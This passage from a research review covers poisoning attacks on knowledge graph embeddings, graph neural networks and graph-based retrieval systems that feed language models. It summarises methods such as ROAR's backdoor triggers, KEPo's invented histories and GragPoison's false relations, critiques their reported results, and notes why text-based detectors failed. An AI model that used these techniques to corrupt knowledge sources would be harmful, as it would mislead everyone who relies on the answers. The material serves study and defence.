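The success of rule-based attacks may still depend on whether the attacker's rule learner matches the victim model. When NCRL was itself used as a link predictor on FB15k-237, it placed 54.1% of correct answers in the top ten. Deletions based on NCRL's own rules lowered this share to 48.4%, but deletions based on RNNLogic's rules raised it to 56.1%.

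### Indicative paths and text

*MaSS* is designed to make the victim model accept a chosen false fact. The attacker adds an "indicative path", a chain of facts from which a model might infer the false one, much like the composition attack in the previous section. According to the paper's theory, success against an unseen model depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. This makes sense because a model is unlikely to draw a conclusion from facts it has barely learned.

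The attack searches for paths that meet this condition, make sense semantically and leave the victim's other predictions largely unchanged. The semantic requirement would presumably exclude absurd triples like some that CRIAGE produced. *MaSS* reports tests on six victim models in what it calls an opaque-box setting, though Memariani and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack.

An attacker who can't see the victim's vectors can also compute substitutes from text. *Exploiting Pre-trained Language Models for Black-box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. According to *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the attack turns the text of each triple into a vector with a pretrained language model, then uses these vectors to find influential triples near the target to delete, or to alter and add. This resembles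 the instance-similarity attack, with the language model's vectors in place of the victim's. The attacker also fine-tunes the language model on sequences of facts from random walks to capture the graph's structure.

*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using large language models as attackers that can also explain their choices. Both methods can draw on knowledge from outside the graph, but only if its entities have informative names or descriptions.

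### Random corruption

The simplest black-box attack needs no information about which triples matter. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues studied it in *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models under Non-targeted Attacks* (2025). The attacker picks training triples at random and replaces part of each with another entity or relation from the graph. Each edit removes a true fact and usually adds a false one.

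*When Confidence Turns Against You*, a study of plausibility scores by Memariani and colleagues, used a version of this attack as its baseline. Corrupting 6% of the triples at random lowered the MRR of eight models by 4% to 9% on FB15k-237 and by 7% to 31% on WN18RR. More elaborate attacks need to lower MRR by more than this to justify the extra work.

### Choosing triples by their scores

The attack that Memariani and colleagues propose makes the same random replacements but uses plausibility scores to choose which triples to corrupt.

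1. Train a surrogate for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and use it to score every training triple.
2. Sort the triples by score and divide them into ten groups of equal size, called quantiles.
3. Choose one quantile and draw triples from it at random until the budget runs out.
4. Replace the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative, and train the victim on the result.

The experiments covered every quantile with budgets of 2%, 4% and 6%, using six random seeds per setting. The five graphs were KINSHIP, UMLS, FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995-h100, which contains facts that software extracted from web text. The eight victim models were DistMult, ComplEx, TransH (a variant of TransE) and five with more elaborate geometry or algebra (RotatE, MuRE, QMult, DualE and Keci). The paper reports 9,792 runs, but the design it describes accounts for only 8,160. A sixth graph would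 account for the difference exactly.

The table shows the percentage by which MRR fell in some of these tests. For the score-based attack, it gives the result for the most damaging quantile.

| Dataset | Model | Random, 2% | Score-based, 2% | Random, 6% | Score-based, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | TransH | 3.2 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 20.6 |
| KINSHIP | DistMult | 2.7 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| UMLS | RotatE | 2.7 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
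| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 4.1 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| FB15k-237 | Keci | 4.4 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| NELL-995-h100 | ComplEx | 0.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| WN18RR | DualE | 1.3 | 37.7 | 30.9 | 44.5 |
| WN18RR | QMult | 1.4 | 0.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 |

Random corruption did more damage in five of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget. Two were RotatE on UMLS, at budgets of 4% and 6%. The others were Keci on FB15k-237 at 4%, MuRE on NELL-995-h100 at 6%, and QMult on WN18RR at 2%.

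The triples whose removal did the most damage were not usually those with the highest scores, which measure how well a triple fits what the model has learned. On KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, they tended to be in the upper quantiles but below the top one, while on the two sparser graphs they more often had low scores. Memariani and colleagues suggest that many other facts support the highest-scoring triples, so removing them does less damage.

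Even so, these figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The figure for the score-based attack is the most damaging of ten average results, picked after measuring all ten on the test set, while random corruption has only one result. A real attacker would have to choose a quantile in advance, or poison the victim ten times to find the most damaging one.

Noise alone would make the most harmful of ten quantiles look better than random corruption. Suppose all the quantiles were equally harmful and the fall in MRR varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. An average over six seeds would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the largest of ten such averages would typically be about 1.9 points too high. The median advantage over random corruption across the 120 combinations was 2.7 points, so choosing the most harmful quantile after the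 fact could explain much of a typical gain, though probably not the much larger gains for TransH on KINSHIP.

Memariani and colleagues also compared individual quantiles with random corruption, using matched seeds and a significance threshold of 0.05. In a two-sided test, about 30 of the 1,200 comparisons would show significantly more damage by chance even if the quantiles made no difference. The significant results are concentrated in neighbouring quantiles on the denser graphs, which is better evidence of a real effect. Choosing the quantile with some seeds and measuring the damage with others would give a fairer estimate of the effect's size.

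The study also provides little evidence about transfer. The surrogate only simulates the victim's scores, and the paper doesn't identify which model was used. If the surrogate always had the victim's architecture, the results show how useful the victim's own scores might be. If one surrogate was used for all eight victims, most of the tests involved transfer. The paper doesn't report results for each pair of surrogate and victim, which would settle the question of transfer.

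### Separation margins

Comparing raw scores across a whole graph has another problem, which Memariani and colleagues address in *Mind The Margins*. Scores for one relation may run higher than for another, so a middling score can mean different things. They instead compare each triple with other possible answers to the same question. For a training triple $(h,r,t)$, the separation margin is

$$\mathrm{Sep}(h,r,t) = f(h,r,t) - b_{h,r}$$

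where $f$ is the model's score and $b_{h,r}$ is the 99th percentile of the scores for all tails that don't occur with $h$ and $r$ in the training graph. If the correct tail scores 5 and this boundary is 3, the margin is 2. A positive margin doesn't mean that the correct tail ranks first. On FB15k-237, about 145 other tails score above the boundary, while on UMLS only one or two do.

The attacker sorts the training triples by margin and deletes some from either end of the list or from one of three bands in between. To add triples, they take existing ones and replace the tail with a wrong one from a chosen part of the range. The experiments covered seven graphs, six models and budgets from 2% to 10%, with random edits for comparison.

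Triples with intermediate margins were usually the most harmful to delete. Memariani and colleagues explain this in a similar way to the result for scores. The model has hardly learned the triples with the lowest margins, so deleting them does little harm. Deleting those with the highest margins also does little harm, because other facts support them. The most harmful additions usually used the tails with the lowest margins, since the resulting triples contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the graph.

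### Margins from an ensemble

An attacker who can't get the victim's scores can estimate margins with several surrogate models. Because each model's margins are on a different scale, the attacker converts them to percentile ranks within each model, then averages each triple's ranks. For example, a triple at the 90th, 50th and 40th percentiles in three models has an average rank of 60.

The table shows the percentage change in DistMult's MRR at a 10% budget, when the attacker used DistMult's own margins and when the attacker used the ensemble. Each figure comes from the strategy with the strongest effect, with random edits counted as one of the strategies.

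| Dataset | Deletion, own | Deletion, ensemble | Worst addition, own | Worst addition, ensemble | Best addition, own | Best addition, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | −10.8 | −16.3 | −4.6 | −6.1 | +4.3 | +4.4 |
| KINSHIP | −12.8 | −15.2 | −7.2 | −7.8 | +1.7 | +6.3 |
| UMLS | −24.7 | −24.7 | −7.3 | −7.9 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| FB15k-237 | −17.1 | −22.4 | −6.3 | −9.8 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| CoDEx-S | −15.3 | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.0 | +11.4 | +9.8 |
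| NELL-995-h100 | −12.9 | −12.3 | −10.3 | −8.7 | +3.7 | +12.9 |
| WN18RR | −17.9 | −30.6 | −3.6 | −3.4 | +0.2 | +9.0 |

On five of the seven graphs, deletions chosen by the ensemble did at least as much damage as those chosen with DistMult's own scores, so this attack may gain little from access to the victim's scores. This is better evidence of transfer than the score-quantile study offers, but the paper doesn't name the ensemble's models, so some may have shared the victim's architecture.

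The results also have the same selection problem as the quantile study, and the tables show the damage from random edits only where those edits did the most. The largest fall in the study, 60.9% for Keci on FB15k-237 after 10% deletions, is the same whether the margins come from Keci or the ensemble, so it probably came from random deletion, the only strategy that doesn't depend on margins. Each setting appears to have been run only once, which would help explain why Keci's MRR fell by 23.7% with a 6% budget but by only 12.3% with 8%.

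### Edits that improve the victim

Some additions raised the MRR, most often when the new tail had the highest margin available. A highly ranked tail that is missing from the graph may well be correct, in which case adding it gives the model a useful fact. The largest gain was 24.7%, for ComplEx on WN18RR with additions chosen by the ensemble.

On WN18RR, additions chosen using a model's own margins did not improve Keci or MuRE at any budget, while those chosen by the ensemble raised Keci's MRR by 4% to 8%. Training a model on its own top predictions may mostly reinforce what it has already learned, including its mistakes, whereas other models' predictions can add new information.

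These gains are a problem for attackers who want to avoid notice. *When Confidence Turns Against You* suggests that a future attack could replace true triples with false ones that score highly and so look plausible. But in *Mind The Margins*, such additions were often the ones that helped the victim, at least when the attacker left the true triples in place. The most harmful additions had the lowest margins, and a moderator who screened new facts with a link predictor, as Banerjee and colleagues imagine, would probably find them the most suspicious.

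## Poisoning graphs that language models answer from

Link predictors complete one triple at a time, but many questions depend on several facts. Systems increasingly answer such questions by looking up facts in a graph and giving them to a language model, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker with no access to the language model may still control some of its input.

### Two pipelines

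Some systems use an existing knowledge graph, such as Freebase or Wikidata. A retriever picks out triples that seem relevant to the question, and the language model answers from them (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, *RAG Safety*, 2025). The attacker adds false triples to the graph.

GraphRAG builds its own graph from documents. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the main steps in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*.

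1. Split the documents into chunks.
2. Have a language model extract the entities and relations in each chunk.
3. Merge the results into one graph, in which all mentions of an entity should share a node.
4. Divide the graph into communities of closely linked nodes, and have a language model summarize each.
5. For each question, retrieve relevant parts of the graph and the summaries, and have a language model answer from them.

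Here the attacker can write only text, and has to rely on steps 2 to 4 to turn it into a harmful graph.

Neither pipeline retrains a language model, so these attacks resemble evasion. (GNNs that use a language model only to compute node features differ because their owners train them on the graph.) Authors call the attacks poisoning because the attacker corrupts stored data in advance, and the damage affects everyone who later asks the question. The name suits GraphRAG better because building the graph is like training, in that the attacker's text has no effect until the owner builds or rebuilds the graph. A system that reads triples directly could use a false one as soon as it appears.

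### Moving the answers to multi-step questions

An earlier attack, ROAR, is poisoning in the strict sense, because it targets embedding models that the owner trains on the altered graph. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* introduced ROAR, and *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested a later version. To find a disease from its symptoms, the targeted model starts from the symptoms' vectors, applies a learned transformation for each relation, combines the results and returns the entity with the nearest vector.

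ROAR can plant a backdoor. The trigger might be any question about diseases that cause a sore throat, and the chosen answer might be a cold. The attacker trains a surrogate on part of the graph and uses gradients to shift the vectors near "sore throat" until questions with the trigger lead to the chosen answer and other questions keep their correct ones. The attacker can't set the victim's vectors directly, so the next step is to find facts that should move them the same way. Each candidate fact gets the score

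$$\mathrm{fit}(v,r,v') = -\lVert \psi_r(\phi^+_v) - \phi_{v'} \rVert$$

where $\phi^+_v$ is the shifted vector of entity $v$, $\psi_r$ is the transformation for relation $r$, and $\phi_{v'}$ is the vector of the other entity. The attacker adds the best-fitting facts, up to 100 in the first version, but only if the relation already links entities of those two types. The attack by Zhang and colleagues on TransE works in much the same way, but for single triples.

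The first paper's success rate of over 99% also depended on adding misleading conditions to the users' questions. On questions about software vulnerabilities, poisoning alone raised the chosen answer's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0 to 0.53, while poisoning combined with the misleading conditions raised it to 0.99.

Xi and colleagues also tested surrogates with a different type of embedding from the victim's. The table shows how much poisoning alone increased the chosen answer's MRR.

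| Question | Same embedding type | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Mitigation | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Treatment | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The paper's conclusion that ROAR transfers is fair for the version that also alters questions, but poisoning alone lost more than half its effect in three of the four cases. Poisoning alone also weakened sharply when the attacker's graph contained less than about 30% of the victim's facts, or 50% for the cyber-security graph.

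The defence was to remove the facts that fitted worst by the same score. Raising the share removed from 10% to 30% cut the attack's success on vulnerability questions by 23 percentage points, but the share of ordinary vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five also fell, from 93% to 72%.

### Adding triples to an existing graph

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the graph and add triples, but can't see the retriever, the language model or the system's answers, and doesn't know the correct answers. Without using gradients, the attack builds a false chain of facts that looks like a reasonable route to an answer.

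One example is a question about the country where *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed. The correct chain runs from the film to Manchester, then to Massachusetts and the United States. Adding one triple that places this Manchester in England creates a second chain, which ends at the United Kingdom. To do this for many questions, the attacker has one language model suggest five plausible wrong answers and another predict the relations that a system might follow. The attacker then follows those relations through the graph and replaces the last step with a link to a wrong answer. If the graph has no suitable chain, the attacker adds one through a random entity.

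The tests covered four systems and two sets of questions about Freebase (WebQSP and CWQ). The attacker could add at most 20 triples per question, while the part of Freebase supplied with each question averaged about 4,200. The table gives F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system finds. The last column shows how often the system's first answer was one of the attacker's. All figures are percentages.

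| System | Questions | No attack | Random triples | Attack | Attacker's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 42.8 |
| RoG | CWQ | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 | 43.2 |
| GCR | WebQSP | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 14.4 |
| GCR | CWQ | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 19.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 18.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 29.0 |
| G-retriever | WebQSP | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 15.0 |

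RoG did much worse than the others, but the attack predicted relations with RoG's own language model, so the attacker in effect had a copy of part of the victim. Zhao and colleagues still call the attack black-box because the attacker never observes the deployed system. The other three systems are a better guide to what an outsider could do, and they lost between 10% and 25% of their F1.

Much of the damage to RoG consisted of extra wrong answers. On WebQSP, it still found at least one correct answer for 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%, but the average share of its answers that were correct fell from 74% to 34%.

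The retrievers offered little protection, as RoG retrieved at least one false chain for over 95% of questions and SubgraphRAG did so for about 87%. The language models were more selective, and on CWQ SubgraphRAG repeated a wrong answer in only about half of these cases. GCR may have been less affected because a general-purpose language model chooses among candidate answers from a model trained on the graph. Zhao and colleagues tested no defences.

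### Why attacks on text retrieval weaken against GraphRAG

An ordinary RAG system stores passages of text and retrieves those most similar to the question. The PoisonedRAG attack adds passages that resemble the question and contain a wrong answer. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that PoisonedRAG worked less well against GraphRAG than against ordinary RAG. Its success rate fell from 97.4% to 68.4% on cyber-security questions and from 69.5% to 58.9% on medical ones. These rates count any wrong answer as a success, so they may include questions that the system would have got wrong without the attack.

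Several steps in GraphRAG can reduce the effect of a false claim. The language model that extracts facts may omit the claim, or describe only the true version if both are in the same chunk. If the false claim enters the graph, it often involves a new entity with few links, and GraphRAG prioritizes relations whose entities have many links. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *KEPo* that hidden instructions to the language model usually contain no entities or relations, so there is nothing to extract.

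Gradients are also less useful against GraphRAG. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses them to find strings of words that make a passage rank highly. GraphRAG's language model tends to paraphrase or cut these strings, and the retriever then compares the question with descriptions of entities instead of the original passages. Attacks designed for GraphRAG therefore try to write text that the language model will extract as intended and that will become well connected in the graph.

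### Shared relations and invented histories

Liang and colleagues' attack, GragPoison, targets relations that several questions depend on. The attacker knows the questions but can't see the documents, the graph or the models. The attacker uses a language model to infer which relations the questions share, then writes text that replaces each of these relations with a false one and presents the change as recent. The attacker also adds text that links the false entity to several others so that it ranks higher. The attack made GraphRAG answer 89.2% of questions wrongly on MuSiQue, a set of general multi-step questions, compared with 57.6% for PoisonedRAG.

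KEPo connects the false claim to the true one instead. The attacker first asks the system the target question to learn its current answer. The attacker then has a language model write an invented history in which the false fact gradually replaces the true one, so that the extracted false facts attach to entities already in the graph and appear to be the latest development.

Chen and colleagues justify this with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text $Y$ of $|Y|$ tokens is after a text $X$:

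$$p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Suppose a false claim of 20 tokens has a probability of $10^{-20}$ given the true fact, so its perplexity is 10. Adding a 20-token history with a probability of $10^{-16}$, after which the claim is almost certain, lowers the perplexity of the whole text to about 2.5. Much of this fall comes from averaging over more tokens, since the perplexity would fall to about 3.2 even if the history were as improbable as the original claim. GraphRAG also doesn't rank text by perplexity, so the argument provides little evidence about retrieval.

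An experiment with LightRAG, a simpler relative of GraphRAG, gives better support. Removing the invented history lowered KEPo's success rate on questions about stories from 63.3% to 36.6%.

The next table compares average success rates (%) over three sets of questions. Local search starts from entities similar to the question, while global search ranks the community summaries. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system, and CorruptRAG is a refinement of PoisonedRAG for ordinary text retrieval.

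| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| GraphRAG, local | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary text retrieval | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

KEPo did best on every graph-based system. CorruptRAG beat GragPoison on all of them, even though GragPoison was designed for GraphRAG and CorruptRAG was not. Chen and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say that text-retrieval attacks are ineffective against GraphRAG. Those attacks do become weaker, by an amount that depends on the attack.

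### Changing a few words

Wen and colleagues propose a targeted attack and an untargeted one. In both, the attacker edits existing documents instead of adding new ones, as someone might edit a Wikipedia page.

The targeted attack looks for a small community in which an entity from the question is highly central. It then has a language model rewrite the few chunks that matter most to that entity's immediate neighbourhood. The attack succeeded 93.1% of the time on *The Little Prince* and averaged 91.3% over that book and two Wikipedia pages on financial crises, compared with an average of 70.4% for PoisonedRAG. The smallest successful change to the book was 48 words out of 94,496, but the average was 155.

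Wen and colleagues call this attacker gray-box, with no access to the finished graph, but the attack uses the graph's communities and the number of links each entity has. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they think it needs white-box access to the database. An attacker with all the documents could build a similar graph, but Wen and colleagues don't test whether the edits would still work if that graph differed from the victim's.

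The untargeted attack doesn't require access to the graph. It makes pronouns and other references slightly ambiguous, so that GraphRAG creates separate nodes for mentions of the same entity. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in a Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, less than 0.05%, lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms left accuracy at 85% on both systems.

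The tests were small, with 20 to 30 questions per document. If there were 20, the number GraphRAG answered correctly fell from 19 to 10. The effect is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain.

The evidence that the edits broke up the graph is weaker. Only 28% of the edges in the original GraphRAG graph remained after 60 words were changed, a loss of about 274 edges. But language models can extract different relations from the same text on different runs, and the paper doesn't compare two graphs built from the unedited page, so some of the apparent damage may be ordinary variation.

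### Defences

Rewording the user's question lowered GragPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points and KEPo's by at most 0.3, because it doesn't remove the false facts from the graph. Two defences against hidden instructions did almost nothing to stop KEPo, which doesn't use hidden instructions.

Detectors that examine the text also did badly. A perplexity filter was barely better than chance at detecting GragPoison text written by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues tried a similar filter, a language-model detector and a check for changes in meaning, and each missed at least 88% of the edits. On a site like Wikipedia, reviewers could find these edits in the page history, but they would still have to recognize them as harmful.

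Labelling each passage with a trust score was the most effective defence, lowering GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. But Liang and colleagues gave every clean passage a score of five out of five and the poisoned ones three, so the defender already knew which sources were doubtful. Scoring whole sources also wouldn't help against edits to a trusted source.

### What transfers between systems

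Changing the language model that writes the answers made little difference to the attacks' success. On LightRAG, KEPo's success rate varied by less than five percentage points across four models on any one set of questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave RoG's retrieved triples to six models, F1 fell by 36% to 46%. This is plausible because the attacks use ordinary statements that any capable language model can understand, rather than patterns specific to one model's weights. However, all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle contradictory evidence differently.

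The model used to write the poison mattered more in some tests. GragPoison's success rate on geographical questions was 76.1% with GPT-4o and 58.7% with Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model that made more mistakes identifying the relations the questions used.

Success rates varied most with search mode and dataset. On MuSiQue, KEPo succeeded 83.2% of the time with GraphRAG's local search but only 10.3% with global search. When Chen and colleagues re-tested GragPoison with local search, it reached 80.2% on MuSiQue, fairly close to the original result, but only 28.7% on a set of medical questions. Liang and colleagues report success rates above 75% on LightRAG and another GraphRAG variant, but the attacker in those tests appears to have known the relevant part of the graph.

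None of the main GraphRAG experiments changed only the language model that extracts the graph. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this step, as did Wen and colleagues. These attacks depend on what that model extracts from the poisoned text, so the results for different answering models don't show whether the attacks would work with a different extractor.

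## Measuring the damage: baselines, defences and certified limits

Most of the results so far come from the papers that proposed the attacks, and each paper chose its own victims, targets and settings. These results show that an attack can work, but they are a poor guide to how much damage it would do elsewhere or whether a much simpler attack would have done as well.

### What a fair test needs

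Ngo and colleagues set out conditions for a fair evaluation of attacks on GNNs, and their benchmark adds a naive attack for comparison. Applied to poisoning, a fair test needs:

- a victim that the tester tunes on clean data, as an owner would, and retrains on the edited graph
- several random splits into training, validation and test nodes, with the spread of the results
- target nodes of different kinds, including well-connected ones
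- a naive attack with the same budget, to show how much of the damage comes from choosing edits well
- victims with defences as well as victims without

None of the six published attacks in the benchmark clearly met all of these conditions in its original tests. SGA, for example, was tested on random target nodes, and the PR-BCD paper included no comparison with Nettack.

The benchmark uses five splits, trains each victim three times per split and attacks 50 targets each time, so each success rate summarizes 750 attacks. Of the 50 targets, ten have the most links, ten have the fewest, ten have the largest classification margins, ten have the smallest, and ten are random. Tuning accounted for more than three quarters of the 453,461 training runs, because a GCN alone had 2,187 combinations of settings to try on every split.

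### The naive attack

One of the benchmark's seven attacks is the naive baseline, L¹D-RND. For each edit, it chooses at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the sampled node that has the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the sampled neighbour whose features, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total.

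This attack needs the links and features but no labels, surrogate or queries, so it is black-box by Ngo and colleagues' definition. The other six are gray-box because they use a surrogate trained on the labels. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after poisoning with one edit per target. GNNGuard is a defended GNN, and GOttack resembles Nettack but is faster and considers fewer candidate links.

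| Dataset | Victim | Naive | FGA | Nettack | PGD | PR-BCD | SGA | GOttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 15.5 | 30.0 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 32.8 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 16.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 25.2 | 34.3 |
| Citeseer | GNNGuard | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| PubMed | GCN | 9.7 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 29.6 | 34.1 | 35.6 |
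| PubMed | GNNGuard | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Against an undefended GCN on Cora, Nettack misled 251 of the 750 targets and the naive attack misled 116. Retraining alone may have flipped some of these predictions, so the gap between the two attacks measures Nettack's effectiveness better than its raw success rate does. Against GNNGuard, Nettack misled 56 targets and the naive attack 52, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. On PubMed, the naive attack damaged GNNGuard more than any other attack did.

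Other defences show the same result as GNNGuard. Across the defended victims in one set of 45 poisoning tests on the citation graphs, the naive attack had the highest success rate in 18. But it was usually the weakest attack on undefended models, and it gained less from larger budgets. A gray-box attacker's extra information therefore helps a lot against an undefended model, but may help little against a defence the attacker has not planned for.

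### Targets with many links

Studies usually follow Nettack in targeting 10 nodes with large margins, 10 with small margins and 20 chosen at random. Well-connected nodes are rare in citation graphs, so few are chosen. When Ngo and colleagues deliberately included them, average attack success rates fell by 9.8 percentage points, and by about 15 points on PubMed.

They also broke down the results of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD by each node's number of links, using evasion tests on four undefended models. On Cora, the average success rate was 88% for nodes with one link, 61% for those with five and 31% for those with ten. On Citeseer, it fell from 84% for one link to about 1% for fifteen. The decline was uneven, probably because few nodes have exactly eleven or twelve links.

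Well-connected nodes are harder to attack in these tests partly because every target gets the same small number of edits. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead set the budget as a share of the target's links, up to 200%, and found that the number of edits needed usually grows in proportion to the number of links. Well-connected nodes can therefore still be attacked, but only with more edits. Fixed budgets are more relevant when an attacker has to create a new account or publish a new paper for each link.

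### Tuned and untuned victims

Attack papers often use fixed settings for the victim model. In the benchmark, tuning both the victim and the surrogate changed success rates by between −16 and +19 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5 points.

Tuning did not consistently help either the attacker or the defender. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned victims were generally easier to attack. SGA's success rate against GIN, a GNN that sums the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, differed by 15 points on average. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made victims more robust, especially GraphSAGE. Owners normally tune for accuracy on clean data, so there is no particular reason to expect tuning to make a model robust.

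Rankings also changed. Tuning the victim models lowered the naive attack's success rate against GIN and GraphSAGE by about 9 points, so its advantage over some published attacks in an untuned comparison might partly reflect poorly tuned victim models.

### Few attacks finish on a larger graph

On ogbn-arxiv, only PR-BCD, SGA and the naive attack finished within the benchmark's limit of 120 hours, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack fit in memory but needed about 21 minutes to choose a single edit for one target. SGA needed about half a second because it searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

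The table gives success rates under poisoning, in per cent. They come from a single split.

| Victim | Edits per target | Naive | PR-BCD | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
| GCN | 5 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 58.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 1 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 5 | 34.7 | 26.0 | 74.7 |

SGA clearly beats the naive attack here, so a graph's size alone does not protect it. PR-BCD does not beat it, although Geisler and colleagues designed PR-BCD for very large graphs. However, they gave it direct access to the victim's gradients, while the version in this table uses a fixed surrogate.

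### How GNNGuard and similar defences work

Attacks on homophilic graphs mostly add links between nodes that have little in common. GNNGuard looks for such links by comparing the vectors $\mathbf{h}_u$ and $\mathbf{h}_v$ of every two linked nodes:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{\mathbf{h}_u \cdot \mathbf{h}_v}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_u \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{h}_v \rVert}$$

Suppose three papers each contain 20 of the listed words. The first shares eight words with the second and one with the third, so the similarities are 0.4 and 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 would keep the first paper's link to the second and remove its link to the third. GNNGuard then gives more weight to the remaining links that connect more similar papers. It repeats the comparison in each layer with that layer's vectors, but carries over part of the previous layer's weights so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly during training.

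Jaccard-GCN, an older defence, applies a similar filter to the raw features once, before training. It was much less effective in the benchmark. With one edit per target on Cora, the attacks misled it 24% of the time on average, compared with 8% for GNNGuard. With five edits, the average success rate against GNNGuard across the citation graphs rose to about 18%, compared with about 52% against undefended models.

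A defended model can have a low attack success rate and still be a poor model. On the heterophilic Chameleon graph, GNNGuard removed every link, so the model ignored the graph and attacks on its links succeeded on 0% of targets. The benchmark also picks its targets from nodes that the victim classifies correctly, so its success rates don't reflect any accuracy that a defence loses on clean data.

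Better features may make similarity filters more useful. Ma, Wang and Yan tested 24 GNNs whose node features came from language models and found them considerably more robust to poisoning than a GNN with simple word features. They also built a filter from the language models' features. In some cases, a GNN trained on the filtered graph was more accurate than one trained on the original clean graph, perhaps because the filter also removed unhelpful genuine links.

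### Attackers who know the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that tests like these are weak evidence that a defence works. A defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes stops attacks that add such links, but an attacker who knows about the filter can choose links that pass it. To measure the effect, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven well-known ones, including GNNGuard, before running any experiments. They then designed separate attacks against each one, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, its parameters and its data.

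They measured robustness by plotting accuracy against the budget and taking the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the links. This avoids the problem with Chameleon, because a defence that discards the graph scores zero. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

Attacks designed for the defence left these scores 40% lower on average than attacks designed on an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set. The most extreme case was SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a version that keeps only its main patterns. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges.

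A first successful attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, while one on SVD-GCN took three days. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, which makes sense because a filter that removes false links can't restore missing ones.

Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models, but this made only a marginal difference. Their result need not contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues' results, because knowing the defence helps only if the attack can use that knowledge. For example, a hard cut-off gives no gradient for the links it removes, so Mujkanovic and colleagues had to switch off such filters while searching for edits, then restore them for the final test. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks tailored to each defence from their benchmark.

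Later defences have tried to rely less on a single property. *GPromptShield* (2026) repeats the argument that attackers can easily get around such properties, and describes a detector that learns from examples of adversarial edges instead. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, train such a detector on one graph and adapt it to others. The detector combines the similarity of two nodes' features with a score from a GCN, and the adaptation concentrates on nodes with few links or dissimilar neighbours.

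Xue and colleagues report that their method beat eight other defences in 78% of the scenarios tested, and they distinguish poisoning by an outsider from attacks by someone who knows the defence. But the detector is trained only on edges added by PGD, so other attacks may differ from what it was trained to detect. Like GNNGuard, the method only removes links.

### What this means for an attacker who doesn't know the defence

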